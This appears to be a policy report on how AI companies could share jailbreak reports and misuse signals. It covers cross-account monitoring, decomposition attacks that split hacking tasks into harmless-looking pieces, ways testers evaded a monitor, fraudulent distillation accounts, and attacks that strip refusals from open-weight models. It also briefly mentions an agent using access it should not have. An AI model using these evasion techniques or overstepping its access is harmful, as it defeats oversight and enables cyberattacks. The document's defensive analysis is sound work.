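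The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) has a broader base than the Forum. The members of Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations, back it, according to *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026). They want companies to report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, warn anyone affected, and turn the lessons into tests and detection rules that others can reuse. SAFE would cover both open and closed systems, and no single company would control its findings. However, it was a draft with an open call for proposals when the group announced it in August 2026.

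The US government's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, was further along. The Treasury runs it, and by July 2026 it was receiving reports and deciding which fixes were most urgent, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. But the order behind it, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs it to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, which are a different kind of flaw from jailbreaks. Gold Eagle would handle a hole that Claude found in a bank's software, but it isn't clear that it has any role if someone finds a way to make Claude attack the bank. It receives reports through a platform with the same full name as VINCE, so adding jailbreaks might require a wider mandate more than new technology.

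### The risk of a leak

A collection of working jailbreaks would be valuable to attackers, and every additional recipient is another place to steal it from. If each recipient has a probability p of leaking it, and the leaks are independent, the probability that at least one of n recipients does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each organisation independently had a 2 percent chance of leaking the information, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of at least one leak would be 11 percent for the Forum's six members and 91 percent for 120 organisations. The small hosts that most need the information probably have weaker security than Google or Microsoft, so they would be among the riskiest to share it with, and the true difference could be larger.

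FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, so attackers have no single large target. Longpre and colleagues note that this reduces the risk without removing it, and each recipient will presumably keep its own copy. Another approach would be to send the actual prompts only to developers that need them to train filters, and to send hosts the finished filter, which could be enough for them. A filter reveals less than a list of attacks, but attackers who obtained it could test new attacks against it in private.

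Keeping a jailbreak secret does very little good once it is on social media. Other jailbreaks become much less useful as models improve. 0DIN, Mozilla's reward programme for AI flaws, found that 130 jailbreaks in its catalogue worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, though the suspension cut the Fable test short. A stolen copy of the catalogue would be far more useful against Opus 4.7 than against Fable.

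Open-weight models don't benefit from this sharing in the same way. In ordinary software, CERT/CC can publish a vulnerability once customers have had time to install the fix. Nobody can install a fix on every downloaded copy of a model, so publishing a jailbreak never becomes harmless. Publication does limited damage because people can train the refusals out of these models anyway. Hosts that rely on the original refusals are more exposed, which is a good reason to publish the general finding but withhold the prompts.

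### Whether one company's fix helps another

When several products use the same piece of software, one fix can often repair all of them. Two separately trained AI models have no shared component to fix, even if the same jailbreak works on both. If one developer trains its model to refuse the jailbreak, the fix is a change to that model's weights, which a rival can't copy into a model with different weights.

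The examples behind a fix are easier to transfer between companies than the fix itself. A company can test a rival's jailbreak on its own model, generate variations, and train its own filter to recognise them. The Forum's agreement expressly allows members to create artificial training data from what they receive. Using the examples this way takes more work than installing a software update, and it is easiest for companies that already have staff who build filters. A small host gains no protection from receiving 500 jailbreaks if it has nobody to work on them.

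Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need reports to include the model, its version, the user's location, and whether the user reached the model through an app, an API or another company's product. Most existing reporting forms ask only for the model's name. Without the other details, a second company may fail to reproduce the jailbreak and wrongly conclude that it isn't vulnerable.

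Some failures have no fix to share. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that when an AI agent finds and uses access it shouldn't have, there may be no patch to issue and no recognisable pattern to block. Krell still supports SAFE, because other companies can learn from an account of what the agent tried. Companies may also reject a fix that works. The classifier that stopped Amazon's technique on Fable also blocked harmless programming requests more often, and a company that mainly serves programmers might prefer to leave the jailbreak unfixed.

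### What competition law allows

Competition law restricts what rivals may agree to, mainly to stop them from fixing prices or holding back products. American companies have been cautious about cooperating on AI safety for this reason. Chris Meserole, the director of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to recognise rivals that copy their models by collecting the models' answers, and that they hadn't discussed how to stop the copying.

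Just Security's analysis suggests that legal uncertainty hinders sharing more than any clear prohibition does. It assumes that existing law permits some sharing of information about AI security risks. But a company's lawyers have to examine each case, and a researcher who has just found a jailbreak may not bother to ask them. In late 2024, the FTC and DOJ withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which had been in place since 2000. As of February 2026, they were planning new ones (Perlman, 2026, *FTC, DOJ Mulling New Competitor Collaboration Guidelines*).

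Computer security companies once had the same worry about competition law. In 2014, the authorities declared that it should not block legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats, and a 2015 law explicitly protected such sharing. That law doesn't cover the newer AI risks.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July 2026, would extend similar protection to AI companies of any size. They could exchange information and help one another with six kinds of serious risk, including the use of AI for biological weapons or cyberattacks. They could also agree to delay a model if they first notified the Justice Department. A company that relied on the protection would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only to reduce those risks. This account comes from a Just Security article by supporters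 of the bill who had drafted their own proposal on the subject.

The law is less of an obstacle to sharing jailbreaks than to joint delays. Telling a rival about a weakness in its filter doesn't raise prices or keep a product off the market, and the Forum's members already share jailbreaks under the present rules. Companies also have commercial reasons not to share, and the bill wouldn't change those because it would permit sharing without requiring it. The bill also covers a narrow list of risks. A jailbreak useful only for writing scam letters would probably fall outside that list, so companies that shared it would face the same legal uncertainty they do now.

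## Sharing signals about users between companies

Reports about jailbreaks don't help against attackers who never use one. In 2025, Anthropic caught a group that had used Claude against thirty targets by giving it small jobs that looked like routine security work, such as mapping a system or checking whether a password worked. Anthropic pieced the campaign together from separate sessions, as Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) recount in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, but all of those sessions were on its own service. If the group had divided the jobs among three AI companies, each company would have seen only a few harmless-looking requests, and the companies could have found the campaign only by sharing what they saw.

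### Finding one task across many accounts

The simplest kind of stateful monitoring compares a request only with earlier ones from the same account, so it fails as soon as the attacker opens a second account. Brown and colleagues built a monitor that looks across accounts in four steps:

1. An AI model reads each new request and the conversation so far, and scores how suspicious they look.
2. Another model turns the conversation into a list of numbers, so that conversations about similar things get similar lists.
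3. The monitor adds the conversation to the group of earlier ones it most resembles, whoever's accounts they came from.
4. If the request looks fairly suspicious, or its group has collected enough moderately suspicious conversations, an AI model reads the worst of them together and decides whether to refuse.

The last step is slow, but few requests reach it, so about 99 percent of traffic suffers almost no delay.

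To test the monitor, the researchers built a combination attack in which the open-weight gpt-oss-120b planned a hacking task and gave the pieces to GPT-5.2 in separate conversations, describing them as ordinary engineering work. Alone, gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of difficult tasks from hacking competitions. With GPT-5.2's help, it solved 37 to 40 percent. A standard monitor, which judges one conversation at a time, caught this attack only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack. The researchers then hid such attacks among harmless conversations, mostly about programming.

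| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |

The stateful monitor was clearly better, but an attack counted as caught if the monitor refused even one of the attacker's requests. Some of the attackers it caught may therefore already have got much of what they wanted. The monitor also did worse as harmless traffic grew, and a real service has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

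The table counts false alarms per conversation, which makes them look less serious than they are. If each harmless conversation independently had a 1.47 percent chance of a refusal, a user with 50 conversations would have a 52 percent chance of at least one (1 − 0.9853⁵⁰). That may be tolerable if the user only has to ask again, but it would make refusals a terrible basis for closing accounts or reporting people to other companies.

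Six testers then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor, with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that they could scatter the pieces of an attack across several groups by varying file names and vocabulary, so Brown and colleagues made the monitor check related groups together. The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers kept reusing variations of the same one under new accounts. Attackers who try one jailbreak at several companies probably leave a similar trail, which would give those companies good reason to compare their suspicious requests.

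### When the same records fit two explanations

The monitor can detect an attack only if the pieces resemble one another or look slightly suspicious. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Bowen Sun and colleagues study a harder case, where honest users ask for exactly the same pieces.

Suppose one account asks for a program that lists the files in a folder, another for one that encrypts a file, and a third for one that uploads a file. The accounts may belong to three students doing homework, or to one person assembling software for extortion. The company's records are identical in both cases, so any rule based on them must treat the students and the extortionist alike. Sun and colleagues prove that more sophisticated analysis doesn't help, because an AI model that studies the requests and answers is still studying the same records.

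The company can therefore stop the attacker only by refusing some honest users as well. It doesn't have to refuse every piece, because the attacker needs them all, so it should choose the piece that the fewest honest users want. If n honest users ask for that piece and the company refuses B of them on average, the attacker's lowest possible chance of success is

1 − B/n

If there are 40 honest users and the company refuses ten of them, the attacker still has a 75 percent chance of succeeding. The company has to refuse all 40 to be certain of stopping the attack.

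Companies can stop attacks while refusing far fewer honest requests if honest users have established accounts and the attacker uses new ones. In the researchers' data, a rule against new accounts could stop every attack while refusing only 0.8 percent of honest requests for the same pieces. When the honest users also had new accounts, stopping every attack meant refusing 17.5 percent of those requests.

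These figures assume that nobody tries again after a refusal. With retries, the company has to refuse the same piece every time, and honest users who try again also use up more of the refusals it can afford. The attacker's lowest chance of success becomes

1 − β / (d × (R − (R − 1) × β))

where β is the share of honest requests the company is willing to refuse, R is the number of attempts, and d is the share it would have to refuse to stop every attack if nobody tried again. If d is 0.8 percent and β is 1 percent, no attack succeeds with one attempt, but 37 percent succeed with two and 92 percent with sixteen.

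This increase depends on counting refused requests. If the company counts honest users who never get an answer, the number of attempts makes no difference. Attackers can also learn from refusals. Simulated attackers who saw only whether each request got through learned which wording and accounts worked best. They typically succeeded 99 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for attackers who never changed their approach. The company learns much less, because it doesn't find out whether it refused an attacker or an honest user.

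### The test on 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues tested this with 91 hacking-related programming tasks that commercial models refused. An open-weight Qwen model with its refusals removed couldn't do the tasks alone, but it could split them into pieces that a protected model would supply. The tasks had 365 pieces, and the researchers collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. A defence was allowed to refuse at most 1 percent of these harmless requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated requests.

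| Defence | Attacks that succeeded at the first attempt | Harmless requests for the same pieces refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Adapted version of Brown and colleagues' monitor | 100% | 0% |
| Best practical defence within the limits | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Perfect knowledge of what each request supplies, tracked account by account | 100% | 0% |
| The same knowledge, tracked across all accounts | 0% | 22.3% |
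| Knowledge of who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

No company could build the defence in the last row from its request records, but it shows that the other defences lacked information about where the answer would go. Those defences could often detect what a request supplied.

The monitor did so much better in its own test partly because Brown and colleagues compared attacks with ordinary traffic and accepted more false alarms. Sun and colleagues compared attacks with harmless users' requests for the same pieces. They had to create these requests artificially, and nobody knows how often real users make them. With only one harmless request per attack request, one defence held attackers to a 40 percent success rate on the first attempt, but 84 percent succeeded within five attempts. Monitoring across accounts is therefore worth having against attacks with unusual pieces, but it probably does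 little against an attack made entirely of common programming questions.

### What pooled records would add

Sun and colleagues list several ways around their limit. A company might have reliable evidence that two accounts are linked, learn from a trustworthy source what happened afterwards, or restrict what people can do with the answers. It could also make new identities expensive. If an attack has four pieces and the attacker tries each piece up to five times, using a new account for every attempt, the attack takes up to 20 accounts. Those 20 accounts would cost $20 at $1 each and $1,000 at $50 each (both prices are invented).

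New identities currently seem easy to get. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Identity checks would make them harder to get, but Toner (2026) told the US Senate that AI companies have to weigh preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access, and that their efforts against misuse have had mixed success. One compromise is a digital credential from a trusted organisation that confirms a user is a real person without giving the AI company their name. An attacker would then have to recruit or impersonate another person for each new identity.

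Conversely, many people can look like one user when they share an account. Anthropic found an account that had sent tens of thousands of messages within days because a reseller was using it to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers. A monitor that treated them as one user could combine a virologist's questions with a programmer's and falsely detect a plot.

If companies pooled their records, they could see pieces of a task that an attacker had split among them. They might also notice that accounts at two companies had the same payment card, email address or IP address. A company that had already investigated and banned someone could warn the others, which might be more useful than sharing many raw logs.

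But if the accounts had nothing in common, the companies would be in the same position as the one big company in Sun and colleagues' proof. They would see all the requests but still not know whether one person was combining the answers. Pooling would also add many more harmless requests to search through, and it couldn't reveal work done on a private computer. Card networks can follow a card number from shop to shop, but AI companies have no identifier that an attacker must reuse.

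### How often a flag is right

Even good detection produces mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a company's 100 million users are malicious, and its monitor flags 90 percent of them and only 0.1 percent of the others. That would be an excellent result, but the monitor would still flag about 100,000 harmless users along with 900 malicious ones.

correct flags: 1,000 × 0.9 = 900

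false alarms: 99,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

Only 0.9 percent of the flags are correct (900 of roughly 100,900). Suppose a second company has the same users and an equally good monitor, and the two monitors' errors are independent.

correct double flags: 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 810

false double flags: 99,999,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 100

A double flag is correct 89 percent of the time (810 out of 910). Requiring two flags makes the companies miss 90 more attackers, but it cuts the number of innocent suspects from 100,000 to 100.

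This only works if the attackers use both companies. If only 100 of the 1,000 attackers do, the companies catch 81 of them, miss 919 attackers, and still flag 100 innocent users. Each company also has to see something suspicious. Both may fail to flag someone who divides a task into harmless pieces, so the example's 90 percent detection rate is far too high for the attacks in Sun and colleagues' study.

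The assumption that the companies' mistakes are independent is even more doubtful. A security researcher who asks one chatbot about malware probably asks others too, and every company's monitor will flag the questions for the same reason. The table shows what happens if the second company repeats some of the first company's false alarms but still catches 90 percent of the attackers the first one caught.

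| Share of the first company's false alarms that the second repeats | Innocent users with two flags | Chance that a double flag is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent mistakes) | 100 | 89% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 45% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 7% |
| 50% | 50,000 | 1.6% |
| 100% | 100,000 | 0.8% |

If the second company repeats every mistake the first company makes, its flag adds no useful information. The result is slightly worse than with one company because the second monitor still misses some attackers.

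Sharing signals can lead companies to make the same mistakes. Filters trained on the same shared jailbreaks may wrongly flag the same honest requests. A reviewer who knows that another company has already flagged a user may also be quicker to conclude that the user is guilty. Reviewers should therefore judge their own company's evidence before they learn what the other company decided, at least when the case isn't urgent.

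### Sharing data on accounts that copy models

The leading American AI companies already share signals about one kind of misuse, the mass copying of their models. Training a model on another model's answers, known as distillation, is often legitimate. But developers who secretly distill a rival's model need so many answers that they open thousands of accounts.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers in more than 16 million exchanges. It traced the accounts to these developers through IP addresses, technical details of the requests and other signs. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests with coordinated timing. In some cases, other companies confirmed seeing the same people on their own services. Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers,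 cloud companies and the authorities. By April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging such information through the Frontier Model Forum, according to people cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

Attempts to copy a model are hard to recognise from a single request. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that each method it describes also has harmless uses. One prompt in Anthropic's report asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A criminal who needs ten answers leaves no such pattern, so success against copying wouldn't show that companies can catch a carefully divided hacking task.

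The sharing has not stopped the copying either. Anthropic later attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool. The rise in attributed exchanges may partly reflect better detection, and nobody has published figures on what the cooperation achieved.

Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several developers buy access from the same resellers. Information about a reseller may therefore be much more useful to other companies than a list of individual accounts, which the reseller can replace. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them and can demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale.

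The dating-app studio, which used models from several companies, is a closer example of an attacker whose requests look harmless to each company. Claude's instructions read like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and the fraud wasn't visible in any single conversation. Anthropic identified it by looking at the wider operation, then told the companies that supplied the other models. This didn't require a shared database, because Anthropic understood the scheme and knew which companies to warn.

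### Lantern and shared fingerprints

Companies have built a much larger system for sharing signals to fight child abuse. Lantern, which the industry group Tech Coalition launched in 2023, had 31 members at the end of 2025, three of them financial companies. Members shared 983,602 signals that year, according to the Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*.

| Type of signal | Number shared in 2025 |
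|---|---|
| Web addresses | 574,702 |
| Hashes | 369,230 |
| Keywords and prompts for AI models | 32,729 |
| Account details | 6,941 |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Companies can compare hashes to find copies of a known image without sending one another the image. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism runs a database of hashes of terrorist material.

Hashes work well for illegal images because such an image is illegal wherever it appears. AI companies could use them to catch exact copies of known jailbreaks, but changing one word of a prompt changes its hash. Hashes don't help when someone splits a harmful task into smaller requests, because no single request is forbidden and honest users may send the same words.

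Account details make up less than 1 percent of Lantern's signals, but they are the closest equivalent to what AI companies would need. In one case, Meta shared information about adults who were arranging to abuse children for money. Block, which owns the payment service Cash App, used it to find 18 connected accounts, and Microsoft found several more on Xbox. Block could see only the payments, so it would have had difficulty connecting them to child abuse without Meta's information. This suggests that a company with clear evidence of a crime can sometimes help others find related activity that would otherwise look innocent to them.

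Members that receive a signal must investigate and find a violation of their own rules before they close an account. In 2025, they took action against 31,504 accounts, not counting any action already taken by the companies that sent the signals. Only 26 companies reported results, so the true number may be higher. This total doesn't show how many signals pointed to innocent people.

Many shared signals don't lead to an investigation. According to the Tech Coalition's *Integrating financial institutions into Lantern*, technology companies in a trial with payment companies shared 1,935 signals, which helped start 108 investigations, or about one for every 18 signals. Signals about AI misuse might lead to investigations less often, because companies would agree less on what counts as a violation and there would be fewer victims to confirm one.

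AI companies had shared few signals of their own through Lantern by the end of 2025. All 5,641 signals that Lantern classed as AI-related that year were web addresses shared by social media companies, mostly links to services that create fake nude pictures. The Tech Coalition planned to add more companies that offer AI products to Lantern in 2026.

### Privacy and private matching

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their employers' secrets, so sharing conversations would expose far more than sharing the hash of an illegal image. Some of those people may not know which company has their data. Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly passed its customers' requests, including passwords and internal code from several companies, to Claude. If Anthropic had shared complete records of the suspicious accounts, it would have spread the secrets of people who thought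 they were using a different model.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to have a legal basis for sharing personal data and to share only what they need for a particular purpose. It has additional rules for data about criminal offences and for decisions with serious consequences that software makes alone. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act limits when communication services may disclose the contents of messages, but is less strict about sharing account details with other companies. How the act applies to chatbot conversations is less clear.

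Lantern's rules give some idea of how a scheme for AI companies could work. Members may share a signal only if the law and their published privacy terms allow it and sharing is necessary and proportionate. When the suspect is a child, the sender takes extra care and may send the signal to just one affected company. BSR, a consultancy that the Tech Coalition hired to examine Lantern before its launch, warns in its *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* that even with such rules, members could share too many private messages to give a signal context, use the data for other purposes, or lose it in a security breach.

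Companies can reduce these risks by using private set intersection, a method for comparing lists of suspicious accounts without showing them to each other. The method adds secret keys to prevent a company from hashing millions of known email addresses and seeing which ones match, as it could if the companies exchanged only hashes.

Suppose company A has the secret number a and company B has the secret number b. Each converts an email address x into a number H(x) and raises it to the power of its own secret, using a type of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work backwards. The companies swap the results, and each applies its secret to the other's list. If both lists contain the same address, the final codes match, because

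(H(x)ᵃ)ᵇ = (H(x)ᵇ)ᵃ

If the companies follow the procedure honestly, they learn only which addresses appear on both lists. A dishonest company could add a particular person's address to its list to find out whether the other company suspects that person, so the companies would need to limit what goes into the lists.

This method protects privacy but doesn't make the signals more accurate. In the earlier example, it would find the users both companies flagged without revealing the other suspects, but if both had wrongly flagged the same 50,000 security researchers, it would match all of them. It also matches only identical details, so an attacker who uses a different email address and payment card at each company won't appear in the results.

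### People barred by mistake

A wrongful ban is much worse if other companies copy it. A programmer who loses access to Claude can use ChatGPT, but one whom every large AI company has banned may be unable to do their job. BSR warned that several companies could act on the same unfounded signal and shut an innocent person out of many services at once. It also expected shared signals to lose some of their context, making mistakes more likely. For example, a company told about a user's request for malware may not know that the user teaches a course on computer security.

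The Tech Coalition's main protection is that each member makes its own decision, but that helps only if members look for their own evidence. If a small company without an investigation team trusts Google's signals, it will copy Google's mistakes. Some of Lantern's early participants also told BSR that signals often lacked the context needed to check them.

People can't challenge a decision they don't understand. BSR noted that a platform might penalise users without notice for something they did on another platform. It also listed several other risks of the programme, including failures to explain decisions, offer an appeal, correct mistakes quickly and delete wrong signals. A detailed explanation from an AI company could help a real attacker avoid detection. But the company could still tell users that another company's information contributed to the decision, and have someone who didn't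 make the original decision hear the appeal.

The result of a successful appeal also has to reach every company that received the signal. Only the company that uploaded a signal to Lantern can remove it, and the Tech Coalition then keeps only a record of the date and type of signal. This is good for privacy, but deleting a signal doesn't by itself reopen an account that another company has closed. A scheme for AI companies could require the sender to tell every recipient when a signal is corrected, and require any recipient that acted on the signal to review its decision.

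## Raising the protection of the weakest deployers

Sharing jailbreaks and warning signals mainly helps companies that already want to protect their models. A careless company can receive every report and act on none of them. Someone with power over that company would have to set and enforce a minimum level of protection. Developers have this power over companies that build products on their models, cloud companies over their customers, and governments over anyone who does business in their territory.

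### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

FAR.AI proposed such a minimum, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, alongside its July 2026 test results. The standard covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. A model meets it if no common jailbreak can reliably get usable help with any of these. Common jailbreaks include untried combinations of known tricks that an attacker could easily find. FAR.AI considers it fair to include these because developers can generate them automatically, as it did, and use them to improve their safeguards.

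Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks, which is the best evidence that known defences are enough. *AI Security Leaderboard* recommends separate filters that assess the whole conversation and detect common ways of disguising text. Other monitors can check the model's written reasoning or its activations for signs that it is about to comply, which helps when the answer is in code. Developers should also train the model so that users can't override the developer's instructions. FAR.AI based this advice on its own testing and on defences that leading developers already use and have described publicly.

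This shows that a developer can meet the standard, but not that it can do so quickly or cheaply. Anthropic and OpenAI had been running layered safeguards for about a year before the test. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 did better than Grok 4.3 in biology but not in the other four fields.

Failing the standard is more informative than meeting it, because FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks and tested ordinary chat rather than models that operate tools on their own. The standard also doesn't cover fraud, and it does little against combination attacks, which needn't send the protected model any harmful requests.

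A model could also pass FAR.AI's test by refusing to discuss chemistry at all, since every request in the test is harmful. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that addresses this problem by measuring both how reliably models refuse harmful requests and how well they answer harmless ones. The index combines four public tests with a new jailbreak test. A legal minimum would need something similar, or companies could meet it with models that refuse chemists' harmless requests.

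It would also have to specify how many attempts an attacker gets. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 would be 25 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra (1 − 0.986²⁰) and 69 percent for Gemini 4 Neon.

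*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard for AI products they buy. That would put pressure on Google and SpaceXAI if they want government contracts, but it would not affect an obscure host that sells to hobbyists.

### What developers can require of wrappers

Wrappers are the easiest deployers to bring up to a minimum level of protection, because they can't switch off the developer's filters. Contracts with wrappers are mainly useful for things the developer can't see, such as who the wrapper's users are and whether a banned user has signed up again.

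On a cloud platform, these obligations can pass through several companies. A clause in AWS's terms, which the archive ConductAtlas reproduces, makes the terms of every outside developer part of the customer's agreement with AWS. A start-up that uses Claude through Amazon therefore has to follow Anthropic's rules as well as Amazon's. AWS also makes customers responsible for what their users type. If it suspects a violation, it may email the address on the account, and it can suspend a customer that doesn't reply.

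AWS notes that each developer on its platform sets its own acceptable-use rules. A wrapper that offers several models could send a request that one developer forbids to the model whose developer has the loosest rules. Developers could prevent this by putting the same minimum terms in all their contracts, such as a requirement that wrappers identify each user by a code. At present, a developer that is alone in insisting on such terms may lose the wrapper's business to a rival.

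Contracts are weakest against people who resell access without permission. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) examines open-source programs that turn free access to AI products into APIs for other people. It traced these programs to 64 services and warned the companies that run those services. The paper recommends that companies explicitly address the pooling and redistribution of free access in their terms, check that each request is entitled to free access, and watch for groups of accounts that use up their allowances together. The technical checks will probably matter more, because new terms are unlikely to deter someone who is already hiding a resale business.

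### Filters at the hosts

Hosts can give open-weight models the outer layers of protection that a download lacks. There are many hosts, and they vary widely. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of services that run AI models, lists 11 large cloud services, six companies that use specially designed chips, and three decentralised services, as well as other hosts and the model developers. It includes only public services that offer at least one of 12 well-known model families, so the full market is larger.

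The big clouds have tools for filtering, but the protection they provide varies.

| Cloud | What it does | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Filters all models except audio models by default | Approved customers can change the filters or the abuse monitoring |
| Amazon | May run classifiers on other companies' models, including versions that customers have fine-tuned on its platform | Its documentation doesn't promise that it checks every model |
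| Google | Sells a filter called Model Armor | When customers connect it through its basic API, it reports violations but doesn't block them |

Microsoft's default filters target hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, copyrighted material and attempts to override a model's instructions. None of these categories is specifically about biological weapons or hacking. The violence filter may catch some requests for weapons, but a technical question about a virus needn't sound violent. A host can therefore turn on all its filters and still fail the Minimal Standard.

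Microsoft makes it fairly hard to turn the filters down. It says customers need approval, and only those with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply. But with Google Cloud's basic connection, customers have to act on the warnings themselves.

Host-side filters can also cover fine-tuned models. AWS may check models that customers have fine-tuned on Bedrock. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes similar checks for customised versions of Amazon's Nova models.

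Attackers could avoid these filters by running a model at home, but the largest models are difficult to run there. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has 397 billion parameters, which would take up about 200 gigabytes even if each were compressed to half a byte. That is more than 12 times the memory needed for the smaller gpt-oss model. A criminal gang can rent or buy suitable machines, but a teenager with a laptop will probably need a host to run the model.

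Customers can't judge a host's protection from the model's name. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) warns that hosts may compress a model, fine-tune it or add safety layers while keeping its name, so an inspector would have to test each service separately. At $4,000 a test, roughly what FAR.AI spent on random attacks against Grok, testing ten models at each of 30 hosts would cost $1.2 million. A government could afford this, but hosts can change a model the day after the test.

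Identity checks are harder for hosts than for companies that rent out computers for training. Ansari discusses a proposal by Egan and Heim to make cloud companies verify customers who develop advanced AI. Those customers are few and easy to identify, whereas a host receives huge numbers of small requests, many of them from programs. A host could check customers once, when they open an account, and apply stricter checks only for its most capable models. Partnership on AI (2024) has published guidance that covers hosts and companies that adapt models, but it is voluntary.

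### Safeguards inside open-weight models

An open-weight developer has to build in whatever protection it can before releasing the model. It can leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, make refusals harder to remove, or delay the release.

Leaving knowledge out of a model's training data looks the most promising. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when it removes material about an entire area of science or engineering. It has worked less well for narrow scientific topics and for simple tendencies such as rudeness. One filtering method needed less than 1 percent of the computing power used to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering is especially difficult for hacking, because defending software requires much the same knowledge as attacking it.

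OpenAI's disappointing result with gpt-oss may partly reflect how little data it removed, since half of a large biology dataset may still be enough to teach a model a lot of biology. Wallace and colleagues explain that OpenAI reused an older filter for hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. They compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, which was about as capable in general but hadn't had its biology data halved. After both models were stripped of their refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

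Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model trained without material on biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a relevant text. An attacker could connect such a model to a search engine to find such texts. The model might be worse at finding the right papers than one that knew the subject, as beginners usually are, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

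Attempts to make refusals permanent have done worse. Developers often report that their models withstand thousands of training examples designed to undo the refusals. But in tests by other researchers, the best methods lasted only several hundred training steps. Casper and colleagues add that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

An attacker may not need any training. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two leading methods on models with up to 8 billion parameters. One, called TAR, rehearses hostile fine-tuning while the developer trains the model. The other, SEAM, is supposed to ruin the model's general abilities if someone trains it to be harmful. These are the results for the largest model on one set of harmful requests:

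| Protection | Harmful answers without an attack | With the stronger of two simple attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 13% | 85% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% |

Kuo and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of up to 96 versions of it worked. This favors the attacker, but ten well-chosen versions did 85 percent as well on average. TAR clearly helped, and Kuo and colleagues' own addition reduced success rates by a further 10 to 20 percent. They argue that these methods suppress compliance without removing the harmful knowledge, so it remains available to anyone who can get around the suppression.

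Delaying the release of a model's weights protects the model completely until then, provided nobody steals them. The developer can offer the model through an API first, see how people misuse it, and decide later whether to release the weights. Casper and colleagues also discuss keeping part of a model on the developer's server while users run the rest. Splitting the model slows it down, and attackers have found it easy to reconstruct small missing parts. Running a fully encrypted model would be safer, but current methods work only for models with tens of millions of parameters, which is thousands of times fewer than needed.

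Developers disclose little about these measures. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, each from a different organisation. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, but none mentioned making safeguards harder to remove or releasing the model in stages. Only OpenAI reported testing what hostile fine-tuning could do. The others may have done more than they documented. A modest first rule could require every developer of a highly capable open-weight model to run the kind of test OpenAI reported before release and publish the result.

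### Legal duties and liability

Existing laws on advanced AI mostly regulate the company that trains a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must test the model against attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, a since-revoked presidential order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. Ansari found that the AI Act, the US order and Britain's non-binding approach attach no duties to the computing power used to run a model.

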